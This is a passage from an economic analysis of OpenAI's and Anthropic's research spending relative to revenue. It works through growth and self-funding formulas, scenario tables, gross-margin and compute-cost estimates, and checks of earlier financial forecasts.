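| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Research compute | about $6.5 billion | $16.29 billion | about 40% | Calculated from press accounts | Estimated |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Research spending | $8.1–9.7 billion | $16.29 billion | 50–60% | Calculated from press accounts | Estimated |
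| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Research compute | $142 million | $53 million | 268% | Epoch AI | Filed |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Research compute | $183 million | $27 million | 678% | Epoch AI | Filed |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Research spending, whole group | $49.3 billion | $350.0 billion | 14% | Annual report | Audited |
| Meta, 2024 | Research spending, whole group | $43.9 billion | $164.5 billion | 27% | Annual report | Audited |

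## The arithmetic of a rising or falling ratio

OpenAI's research spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its research intensity fell from 211% to 147%. Two formulas explain this. The first calculates the ratio from the growth of research spending and revenue. The second divides research spending into the part that a company's own revenue can cover and the part that it can't. Both follow from the definitions of their terms, so they hold for every company in every year, and only the numbers put into them are uncertain.

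### Growth in research and growth in revenue

Write D for a company's research spending in one year and V for its revenue, so that its research intensity R is D ÷ V. Over the next year, research spending grows by a factor r and revenue by a factor g. A factor of 2 means that the amount doubles, and a factor of 1 means that it stays the same. Next year's research spending is r × D and next year's revenue is g × V, so:

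next year's R = (r × D) ÷ (g × V) = R × (r ÷ g)

OpenAI's research spending grew by a factor of 2.46 from 2024 to 2025 (19.18 ÷ 7.81), and its revenue grew by a factor of 3.53 (13.07 ÷ 3.70). Dividing the first factor by the second gives 0.695, so the ratio of research spending to revenue fell from 211% to 147% (211% × 0.695).

The ratio falls whenever revenue grows by a larger percentage than research spending, even if research spending is growing fast. It can also rise while a company is cutting research spending. If research spending falls by 10% and revenue falls by 20%, the ratio rises by 12.5% (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125).

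The same formula works for any cost. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending grew by a factor of 1.64 and its revenue by a factor of 2.44, so compute fell from 72% of revenue to 48%. In the third quarter, compute spending grew by a factor of 1.77 and revenue by a factor of only 1.47, so the share rose to 58%. Compute spending grew at a similar pace both times, so the ratio changed direction mainly because revenue growth slowed.

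Over longer periods, revenue has outgrown compute spending by much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Epoch AI fitted trends to both companies' annualised revenue, starting when each reached $1 billion, and found that it grew 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and 10-fold at Anthropic. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. If those trends continued, compute spending as a share of revenue would fall by about 12% a year at OpenAI (3 ÷ 3.4 = 0.88) and 60% a year at Anthropic (4 ÷ 10 = 0.4). Anthropic's share has recently fallen faster than that, by two-thirds between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

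### How much research a company can pay for itself

The budget formula starts from the operating loss:

operating loss = cost of revenue + research + sales and administration − revenue

Moving research to one side and dividing everything by revenue gives a second expression for research intensity:

R = m − a + L

Here m is gross margin, a is the share of revenue spent on sales, marketing and administration, and L is the operating loss as a share of revenue. L is negative if the company makes an operating profit.

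In OpenAI's 2025 accounts, m was 42.6%, a was 55.9% and L was 160.1%. The formula gives 42.6 − 55.9 + 160.1 = 146.8%. Dividing research spending by revenue gives 146.7%, and the difference comes from rounding in the published figures.

The first two terms, m − a, are the self-funding level, the research intensity that a company can pay for from its own revenue. A company that spends exactly this share on research breaks even on its operations. If it spends more, L is positive and someone else has to cover the difference. OpenAI's self-funding level was −26% in 2024 and −13% in 2025, so its revenue paid for no research in either year. A higher gross margin raised the level by about 14 percentage points, and a slightly larger share of revenue going to sales and administration lowered it by about one.

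The self-funding level is easier to compare between companies than gross margin. It subtracts both cost of revenue and marketing, so it is the same whichever of the two a developer records the cost of serving free users under.

Anthropic's self-funding level can be roughly estimated for the first half of 2026. The trade publication R&D World puts the company's research and development spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, which supports reading Kahn's similar figure as total research spending, including pay. Based on the revenue and operating loss that EconoTimes took from the filing, research spending was about 60% of revenue and the operating loss about 4%, so the self-funding level was about 55%. If research took only 50% of revenue, the low end of the range estimated from the compute bill, the self-funding level was about 46%. Both estimates are far above OpenAI's self-funding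 level in 2025.

### Why an operating loss differs from cash burn

The operating loss counts costs when a company incurs them, whether or not it pays for them in cash. Suppose the invented company with $100 million of revenue and an operating loss of $55 million pays its staff $10 million in shares and buys $15 million of its computing with credits from an investor. Neither expense uses cash, so excluding them leaves a loss of $30 million. The $20 million of depreciation on its servers doesn't use cash this year either, and excluding it leaves $10 million. But the company also paid $80 million for those servers, which the operating loss doesn't include, so its cash burn is $90 million.

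OpenAI's cash burn has been much smaller than its operating loss. In the first half of 2025 the company burned $2.5 billion, or 58% of its revenue of about $4.3 billion, according to Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg in *OpenAI's First Half Results*. Its operating loss for the whole year was 160% of revenue. The company may have burned more cash in the second half, but shares for employees were among its largest expenses and used no cash. Paying bills late also lowers cash burn temporarily. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to the accounts Zitron published. Any part of that debt incurred during the year added to the 2025 operating loss but will add to cash burn only when OpenAI pays it.

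Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Stock pay and noncash charitable contributions account for about half of the $4.6 billion difference. The rest probably comes from depreciation, interest on the company's large cash holdings and differences in the timing of payments. In the third quarter, adding back $2 billion of charitable charges and $1.1 billion of stock pay turns an operating loss of $567 million into a profit of about $2.5 billion, which matches the adjusted operating margin of 15% that Nolan reports.

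The calculations below start from operating losses, so "outside money" includes shares and credits as well as cash. An employee who accepts shares instead of cash is in effect investing in the company. A company that pays its researchers mostly in shares would need to raise less cash than the calculated amount, and one that builds its own data centers would need to raise more.

### Three scenarios from OpenAI's 2025 figures

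The scenarios in this section are illustrations of the arithmetic and not forecasts. All three start from OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and research spending of $19.18 billion. They also assume a self-funding level of 35% from 2026 onward, a round number between OpenAI's −13% and Anthropic's 46% to 55%. Writing s for that level, the outside money a company needs in a year is:

need = (R − s) × V

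In the "repeated growth" scenario, research spending grows by a factor of 2.46 and revenue by a factor of 3.53 every year, as OpenAI's did from 2024 to 2025. In "equal growth", both double each year. In "slow revenue", research spending doubles each year but revenue grows by a factor of only 1.5.

| Scenario | Illustrative result | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated growth | Research intensity | 102% | 71% | 49% | 34% |
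| Repeated growth | Outside money ($ billion) | 31 | 59 | 82 | none |
| Equal growth | Research intensity | 147% | 147% | 147% | 147% |
| Equal growth | Outside money ($ billion) | 29 | 58 | 117 | 234 |
| Slow revenue | Research intensity | 196% | 261% | 348% | 464% |
| Slow revenue | Outside money ($ billion) | 31 | 66 | 138 | 284 |

If revenue grows by 253% every year, research intensity reaches the self-funding level after about four years, and the company needs about $172 billion of outside money in the meantime. Its revenue would have to reach $576 billion in 2028 and about $2 trillion in 2029, nearly six times Alphabet's 2024 revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. OpenAI has already done so from a much larger base, but four more years of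 253% growth would be far more exceptional.

If revenue and research spending both double every year, research intensity stays at 147% and the need for outside money doubles too. The company can't become self-supporting by growing this way, because each new dollar of revenue comes with $1.47 of new research spending.

In the slow-revenue scenario, a company might not cut its research spending, because it may already have committed to buying the computing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that about $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030, while much of its revenue isn't under long-term contract. Spread evenly over the 17 quarters from October 2026, those commitments average about $26 billion a quarter, more than two and a half times the compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Much of this capacity is presumably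 for serving customers. If too few customers came, Anthropic could try to resell the computing or give it to its researchers. Giving it to researchers would increase research spending, so the ratio would rise because of both that increase and the lower-than-expected revenue.

The three companies need similar amounts of outside money over the first two years: $90 billion with repeated growth, $88 billion with equal growth and $98 billion with slow revenue. An investor who looked only at the amounts raised through 2027 could hardly tell the company that will soon support itself from the one whose costs are outgrowing its revenue, but research intensity distinguishes them in the first year.

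### How the need for money can grow while the ratio falls

With repeated growth, research intensity halves between 2026 and 2028, but the yearly need for outside money rises from $31 billion to $82 billion. The gap between research intensity and the self-funding level shrinks from 67 percentage points to 14, about a fifth of its earlier size, while revenue grows more than twelvefold, so the smaller gap amounts to more money.

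The formulas also give the point at which the need stops growing. From one year to the next, research spending rises by D × (r − 1), while the amount that the company's own revenue can cover rises by s × V × (g − 1). The need for outside money grows as long as the first amount is larger. Dividing both by revenue gives the condition:

R × (r − 1) > s × (g − 1)

If R&D spending grows by a factor of 2.46 a year, revenue grows by a factor of 3.53, and the self-funding level is 35%, a company with a research intensity of about 61% will need the same amount of outside money the next year. Above 61%, it will need more, even though the ratio is falling. Research intensity is 71% in 2027, so the need rises again in 2028. Research intensity falls to 49% in 2028, and the need disappears in 2029.

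OpenAI's operating loss fell as a share of revenue in 2025 but more than doubled in dollars. A smaller divergence followed in 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109% because revenue rose by almost half, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion.

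Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites figures from The Information that put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at roughly $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about −122%. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion, so the loss apparently grew faster than revenue in the second quarter. The comparison is uncertain because the first-quarter margin may use a different definition.

These figures are losses, but the budget formula relates them to research spending. Research intensity R equals the self-funding level plus the loss L, so an adjusted loss of 109% means OpenAI spent more than its revenue on research in the third quarter, unless its self-funding level was below −9%. If that level had already reached 35%, research intensity was about 144%. A better gross margin would therefore imply more research for the same loss, and an outsider who sees only the loss can't tell a company whose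 customers are expensive to serve from one with a very large research program.

### Which assumption matters most

The number of years until research intensity falls to the self-funding level is:

years = log(R ÷ s) ÷ log(g ÷ r)

The next table starts from repeated growth and makes one assumption at a time 20% less favourable. The 20% change applies to the whole growth factor, so revenue is multiplied by 2.83 each year instead of 3.53.

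| Assumption (illustrative) | Years to self-funding | Outside money in 2028 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated growth, unchanged | 3.9 | 82 |
| Revenue grows 2.83 times a year | 10.2 | 181 |
| Research grows 2.95 times a year | 7.9 | 289 |
| Self-funding level is 28% | 4.6 | 123 |
| Research intensity starts at 176% | 4.4 | 139 |

Slower revenue growth delays self-funding the most, and faster research growth adds the most to the bill in 2028. The starting ratio and the self-funding level have much less effect on the timing because they set a fixed gap, while the growth factors compound every year. When the two growth factors are close together, log(g ÷ r) is close to zero, and a small change in either one can add many years.

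The self-funding level matters more if it fails to turn positive. If OpenAI's level had stayed at −13%, growth would never make the company self-supporting, and it would need about $360 billion in outside money in 2028 instead of $82 billion. In all of the scenarios, the level also rises from −13% to 35% in a single year. A gradual improvement would make the first years more expensive.

Recent evidence suggests that the repeated-growth scenario is too optimistic about both growth factors. OpenAI had about $22.4 billion in revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. To match the scenario's $46 billion for the year, it would need nearly $24 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice its third-quarter revenue. Dina reports that the company ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter. If OpenAI takes in $14 billion in the fourth quarter, its revenue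 for the year will be about 2.8 times that of 2025.

Computing costs may have grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This covers serving customers as well as research, so research spending may have grown more slowly. With revenue growing 2.8 times, research intensity for 2026 would fall modestly from 147% to about 129% if research spending again grew 2.46 times, but would rise to about 157% if it tripled. The direction of the change is therefore uncertain until OpenAI publishes its research spending.

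Earlier estimates of when these companies' revenue will cover their spending showed the same sensitivity to growth rates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) compared the growth of revenue with the growth of the capital that companies had received, used as a proxy for what they needed to spend. OpenAI's capital was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and its revenue by a factor of 3.2, so revenue might catch up in 2029. Anthropic's capital was growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, but estimates of its revenue growth ranged from 2.6 to 11.5. Revenue would never catch up at the low end of that range and would do so quickly at the high end. Heninger drew no conclusion. Anthropic's revenue then grew almost twelvefold in 2025, slightly above the top of the range.

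In practice a company can't choose the two growth factors separately. If it cuts research to lower r, it may have to sell an older model against better rivals a year later, in which case g will fall too. Whether the cut brings the company closer to covering its own costs depends on how much revenue the lost research would have earned, which neither formula includes.

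## Revenue growth, serving costs and published projections

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than almost any earlier company of their size, which is the main reason their research spending has fallen as a share of revenue. You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August 2026. The total roughly tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and grew at a pace of 7.5-fold a year in the first months of 2026.

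Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them, which inflates Anthropic's growth when measured alone. The total still mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic reports cloud sales gross and OpenAI reports them net, but the effect is small. If cloud partners kept the largest amount consistent with Anthropic's accounts, combined growth from January to August 2026 would be about 3.3-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

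You and Bye noticed signs of a slowdown during 2026. The combined total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to around $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. Recognised revenue figures, which run to the end of September, show the same pattern. Sacra gives OpenAI's revenue for the first two quarters, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the third.

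| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Combined ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.4 | |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 75% |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

Growth of 48% a quarter for a year multiplies revenue about 4.7 times, the same pace as in 2025. The third quarter therefore looks like a return to the previous year's rate after an exceptional spring.

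Anthropic's growth fell much more sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to nearly 50%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weaker for a time relative to its rivals', mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would still have been only about 52%.

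### Whether the growth can last

You and Bye start from the usual expectation that growth slows as a company gets bigger. Revenue triples, then doubles, then grows by 50% a year, and eventually by 20% to 30%, like that of a mature technology giant. On this view, the faster growth of 2026 was temporary and came from coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion annualised in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

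AI may instead cross more thresholds of this kind, such as handling large projects or office work outside programming, with each setting off its own wave of adoption. You and Bye distinguish between diffusion, in which existing models reach more users, and progress, in which better models become worth paying more for. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, but progress could keep revenue growing as long as the models keep improving.

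According to Rijo's account of Anthropic's filing, the company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold over the same period. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly three-quarters of the revenue came from organisations that had already been paying a year before. That counts against the simplest account of diffusion, in which growth comes from new customers. But diffusion can also happen within an existing customer, as when a bank first buys access for fifty programmers and later for five thousand. That growth stops once every programmer has access.

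Revenue cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely. If the two companies' revenue continued to triple every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, a calculation You and Bye call very naive. Research intensity could stop falling long before that. If revenue grows by 50% a year, research intensity falls only when research budgets grow by less than 50%, and OpenAI's research budget grew by 146% in 2025.

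### What serving customers leaves for research

A company has to pay for the computing used to serve its customers before it can spend revenue on research. With sales of $35 billion, a gross margin of 33% leaves about $12 billion for research, marketing and everything else, while a margin of 85% leaves about $30 billion. Published estimates of gross margin cover nearly that whole range.

| Company and period | Gross margin | Basis |
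|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 28% | Audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 40% | OpenAI's adjusted figure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 43% | Audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% | OpenAI's adjusted figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | Projection in the press |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 29% | All computing counted as serving |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 44% | Projection, all computing counted as serving |
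| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | Press accounts of the filing |

The two sets of OpenAI figures move in opposite directions. The adjusted figures come from a Reuters report by Babu and Rooprai. *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* attributes the drop in margin from 40% to 33% to a fourfold increase in inference costs. Sacra puts those costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, which implies about $2.1 billion in 2024. Inference therefore rose from 57% of revenue to 64%, roughly in line with the adjusted margins. But the audited accounts put the entire cost of revenue at $7.5 billion. Either the $8.4 billion figure was too high or OpenAI booked at least $0.9 billion of inference on another line, probably marketing, which could include the cost of serving free users. In both cases, the self-funding level still improved from −26% to −13%.

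OpenAI's target for the adjusted margin was 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. It missed that target by 13 percentage points, or about $1.7 billion on 2025 revenue. Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. That would be 40% of the roughly $35 billion of revenue OpenAI now expects for the year, down from 64%, though OpenAI's spending has since run well above plan.

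The low figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note by the data company PitchBook. Its analyst took computing costs of 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and a projected 56 cents in the second, and treated the remainder as gross margin. Because this method counts all computing, including research, as a cost of serving customers, the results are lower limits on gross margin. By the same method, Anthropic's actual margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third.

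Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, so a gross margin of 45% would mean it spent nothing on research compute. That is very hard to believe, because the company was training new models throughout, but the true margin could still be some way below 85%.

The margin also depends on who the customers are. PitchBook estimates that developers who send Anthropic's models large volumes of work yield a margin of only 15% to 25%, and that subscribers who use the chatbot lightly could yield more than 60%. These are an outsider's guesses, and they appear too low given the 85% figure. But light users plausibly do yield a higher margin, since they pay the same monthly fee as heavy ones. If a company's growth comes mainly from heavy users, its margin can fall even as each answer costs less to produce.

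### The price of computing bought at short notice

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its computing bill. It has not published how much more this capacity cost than the same capacity would have under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 30%, Anthropic paid about $1.2 billion extra, and its computing bill would otherwise have been 51% of revenue instead of 58%. If the premium was 50%, the bill would otherwise have been 48% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. A 50% premium would therefore account for the whole increase in that share, provided the second quarter included little short-term capacity.

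A 30% premium is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during 2026, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that it rents from SpaceX. PitchBook puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month from July 2026, after an initial discount, and notes that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic counts the deal as short-term, the rent makes up $3.75 billion of the quarter's $5.0 billion.

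PitchBook had named the third quarter as the test of whether Anthropic's lower computing costs would last. It would consider the improvement structural if the computing cost per dollar of revenue kept falling at the full Colossus price, and a result of timing if that cost rose. The cost rose from 48 cents to 58 cents. This fits the pessimistic reading, but the test is a poor one because giving researchers more chips could also have raised the cost.

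Higher computing prices raise research intensity because the same experiments cost more and serving customers leaves less revenue to pay for them. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% between the quarters, and Nolan attributes most of the drop to the short-term capacity. Anthropic plans to replace that capacity with cheaper computing from its own dedicated data centers as they open.

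### Chips for customers or chips for researchers

Over a few months, a company has a more or less fixed number of chips, so it can't sell the computing time it gives to researchers. Its accounts record only what that time cost. When demand exceeds capacity, the company forgoes the revenue the time would have earned, which can be several times that cost.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from about $2.4 billion of computing for customers, or $6.80 per dollar. If it had moved a tenth of its research computing, worth $0.65 billion, to serving customers at the same revenue per dollar, its revenue would have been about $4.4 billion higher, and research computing would have fallen from 40% of revenue to 28%. The real gain would be smaller, because the customers still waiting may be less willing to pay and there may not have been enough of them. OpenAI earned only about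 $1.56 per dollar of inference in 2025, so the same move would have added much less to its revenue.

The difference also affects how much each company can afford to pay for extra capacity. At $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent on inference, Anthropic can pay double the usual price for computing and still serve customers at a large profit, so buying expensive capacity to serve them made more sense than taking capacity from researchers. At OpenAI's 2025 costs, a 50% increase in the price of inference would have used up nearly all the revenue from inference.

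Scarcity also affects how researchers use the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with less computing than GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and chips to use more. New methods had made the later stage of training, which develops a model's reasoning, far more productive. By Epoch AI's illustrative figures, $2 million spent on that stage could replace nine-tenths of a $200 million initial training run. OpenAI scaled up the later stage on a smaller model because using the new methods on a bigger one would have required many more experiments, and rivals were already ahead in coding.

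Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, most of it for experiments. A smaller model is cheaper to run, though Epoch AI couldn't tell how much that influenced OpenAI's choice of model size. Where running costs do influence that choice, researchers are working to improve the gross margin that later pays for research.

### The limit set by the world's supply of chips

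OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been able to expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total has grown, because others were using most of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Together with SpaceX's AI business and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably had less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

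That headroom is finite. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies start with 20% of the total and keep those rates, their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. If all five developers grew that fast from a combined share of 45%, they would reach 100% in less than three years, around the end of 2028.

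From then on, their computing could grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expects total spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027, so two doublings would bring it to $4 trillion a year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

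A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily lower research intensity. It would slow the growth of research compute, but it would also limit how many customers a company could serve, and it could raise chip prices. The outcome would depend on how companies divided their chips between research and serving customers. In the longer run, it would depend on how much the shortage slowed improvements in their models.

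Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given reliability, based on how long the tasks would take a person. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve because companies use compute to find better ones. Since time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. Under the slower compute growth OpenAI was then projecting, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

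The model does not include revenue, so it does not imply a particular research intensity, but it does give reason to expect that a compute slowdown would eventually slow revenue growth too. The seven-year figure rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is OpenAI's compute plans, which the company has since revised, most recently upward. The second is Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that AI does not speed up AI research without more computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

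### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecast for 2030 revenue within a year. In late 2025 it expected about $200 billion (Fortune, 2025). The forecast was more than $280 billion by early 2026 and $350 billion in a July presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Revenue in 2030 | Spending on compute to 2030 | Cash burn |
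|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $200 billion | | $115 billion through 2029 |
| Early 2026 | over $280 billion | $600–665 billion | $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027 |
| July 2026 | $350 billion | about $856 billion | $278 billion, 2026–2030 |
| December 2026 | | | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 |

Stan cautions that the July compute figure includes infrastructure and the earlier target may not have, so some of the increase could come from a difference in what was counted. Partners also finance many of OpenAI's data centers, which keeps part of the cost out of its cash burn.

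In its early-2026 forecast, OpenAI planned to spend $665 billion on training and running models, with nearly $440 billion of that, or about 66%, going to training, according to The Decoder. In 2025, research accounted for 64% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and serving combined. OpenAI was therefore planning for research to keep about the same share of computing spending even as the number of customers multiplied.

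These totals allow a rough estimate of the ratio. If training takes 66% of the newer $856 billion, research compute comes to about $565 billion over five years. OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026. If revenue grew at a steady rate from there to $350 billion in 2030, the five-year total would be about $760 billion, and research compute would average 74% of revenue. OpenAI now forecasts faster growth in 2027, which would raise total revenue to about $880 billion and lower the average to 64%. Including researchers' pay and data would raise both percentages.

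The comparable figure for 2025, counting only research payments to Microsoft, was 81%, so the planned five-year average is not much lower. But research's share of revenue would have to fall steeply over the five years. OpenAI intends to stop burning cash in 2030, when it would earn 40% or more of the period's revenue, so the share has to be well below the average by then and well above it in the first years.

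Results for 2026 are consistent with the high starting point. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a third-quarter operating loss of about $13.5 billion including stock pay, or 135% of revenue. The 2025 loss was 160% of revenue. Under the budget formula, OpenAI spent more than its entire revenue on research in the third quarter of 2026 unless its self-funding level was below −35%.

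OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027, while its cash burn will fall slightly in dollars and drop from 129% of revenue to 38%. If its self-funding level reached 35%, that burn would imply research spending of about 73% of revenue, or $77 billion. If the level were zero, research spending would be about 38% of revenue, or $40 billion. Both estimates are approximate because cash burn excludes stock pay and includes equipment purchases.

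The revenue forecast requires rapid growth, but at close to the recent rate. A total of $35 billion for 2026 implies about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter. Revenue would then have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027, compared with an average of about 30% a quarter since the beginning of 2026.

The forecast for 2030 depends on businesses that are still small. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI projected $100 billion of advertising revenue in 2030 and 2.75 billion weekly users, about three times as many as ChatGPT has had in 2026. Advertising revenue reached an annualised $1 billion in August 2026, so it would have to more than triple every year to meet the projection. That growth would affect research intensity more than the revenue alone suggests, because OpenAI already pays to answer free users' questions and placing an advertisement beside an answer adds little to that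 cost. Most of the new revenue would therefore be available for research.

### Projections for Anthropic

PitchBook calculated the revenue and margins Anthropic would need in 2030 to justify its June 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The free cash flow margin in PitchBook's scenarios is the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and capital expenditure. Subtracting it from gross margin gives the share of revenue available for all costs other than the cost of revenue.

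| Case | Revenue in 2030 ($ billion) | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | Left for other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 150–200 | below 35% | 15–20% | below 15–20% |
| Base | 250–350 | 40–50% | 30–35% | about 10–15% |
| Priced in | 345–450 | 40–50% | 30–35% | about 10–15% |
| Bull | 400–500 | 55% or more | 40–45% | about 10–15% or more |

PitchBook's scenarios constrain Anthropic's profits much more than its research. PitchBook's gross margin treats all computing as a cost of revenue, so the 50% to 60% of revenue that the base case allows for that cost includes research compute. Excluding that compute, research would have to shrink to less than 15% of revenue, about Alphabet's level. If serving customers still took only 15% of revenue, as it apparently did in the first half of 2026, up to 45% would be available for research compute. Total research intensity could be as high as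 about 55%, close to what Anthropic spends now.

The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts by adding together estimates for each product, price tier and type of customer. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) used this method to predict that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but this included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which could not have been predicted from AI sales. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, so the forecast was about right for the underlying business. As with OpenAI's losses, the profit alone doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on research.

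### How earlier projections turned out

Several forecasts can now be checked. Augment quotes Anthropic's projection for the second quarter of 2026, and the December figures for OpenAI are its latest estimates for a year that hasn't ended.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Projected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 adjusted gross margin | OpenAI | 46% | 33% |
| OpenAI, 2025 research compute | Epoch AI, from press reports | about $9 billion | $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft alone |
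| OpenAI, 2026 revenue | OpenAI, July 2026 | about $36 billion | about $35 billion expected |
| OpenAI, 2026 cash burn | OpenAI, early 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion expected |
| Anthropic, second-quarter 2026 revenue | Anthropic | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic, second-quarter 2026 operating profit | Anthropic | $559 million | $974 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 revenue | PitchBook, June 2026 | $35–44 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |

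OpenAI's large forecasting misses are all in its costs. Its revenue is almost exactly in line with its July forecast, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes the extra $20 billion of cash burn to spending that accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Forecasters underestimated Anthropic's revenue. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, Anthropic would take in about $50 billion in 2026, well above PitchBook's range.

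This record casts some doubt on the forecast that OpenAI's cash burn will fall from 129% of revenue to 38% in a single year, more because of the company's costs than its revenue. In its early-2026 plan, OpenAI expected cash burn to more than double in 2027, to $57 billion. It now expects to burn $40 billion that year, so it has in effect moved some of the spending earlier.

### Revenue earned and revenue expected

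Revenue growth lowers research spending as a share of revenue by increasing the denominator, but expected growth raises the share because managers and investors approve research budgets according to what the next models might earn. A company that expects to have three times as many customers next year can reasonably spend more on research this year than it takes in as revenue.

OpenAI's accounts are consistent with budgets set this way. Its research spending was 211% of revenue in 2024 and 147% in 2025, but as a share of the following year's revenue it was 60% and then 55%. Two years can't establish a rule. Still, if a company does keep research near a fixed share of next year's revenue, its current ratio depends only on how fast it expects to grow:

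research ÷ this year's revenue = (research ÷ next year's revenue) × expected growth factor

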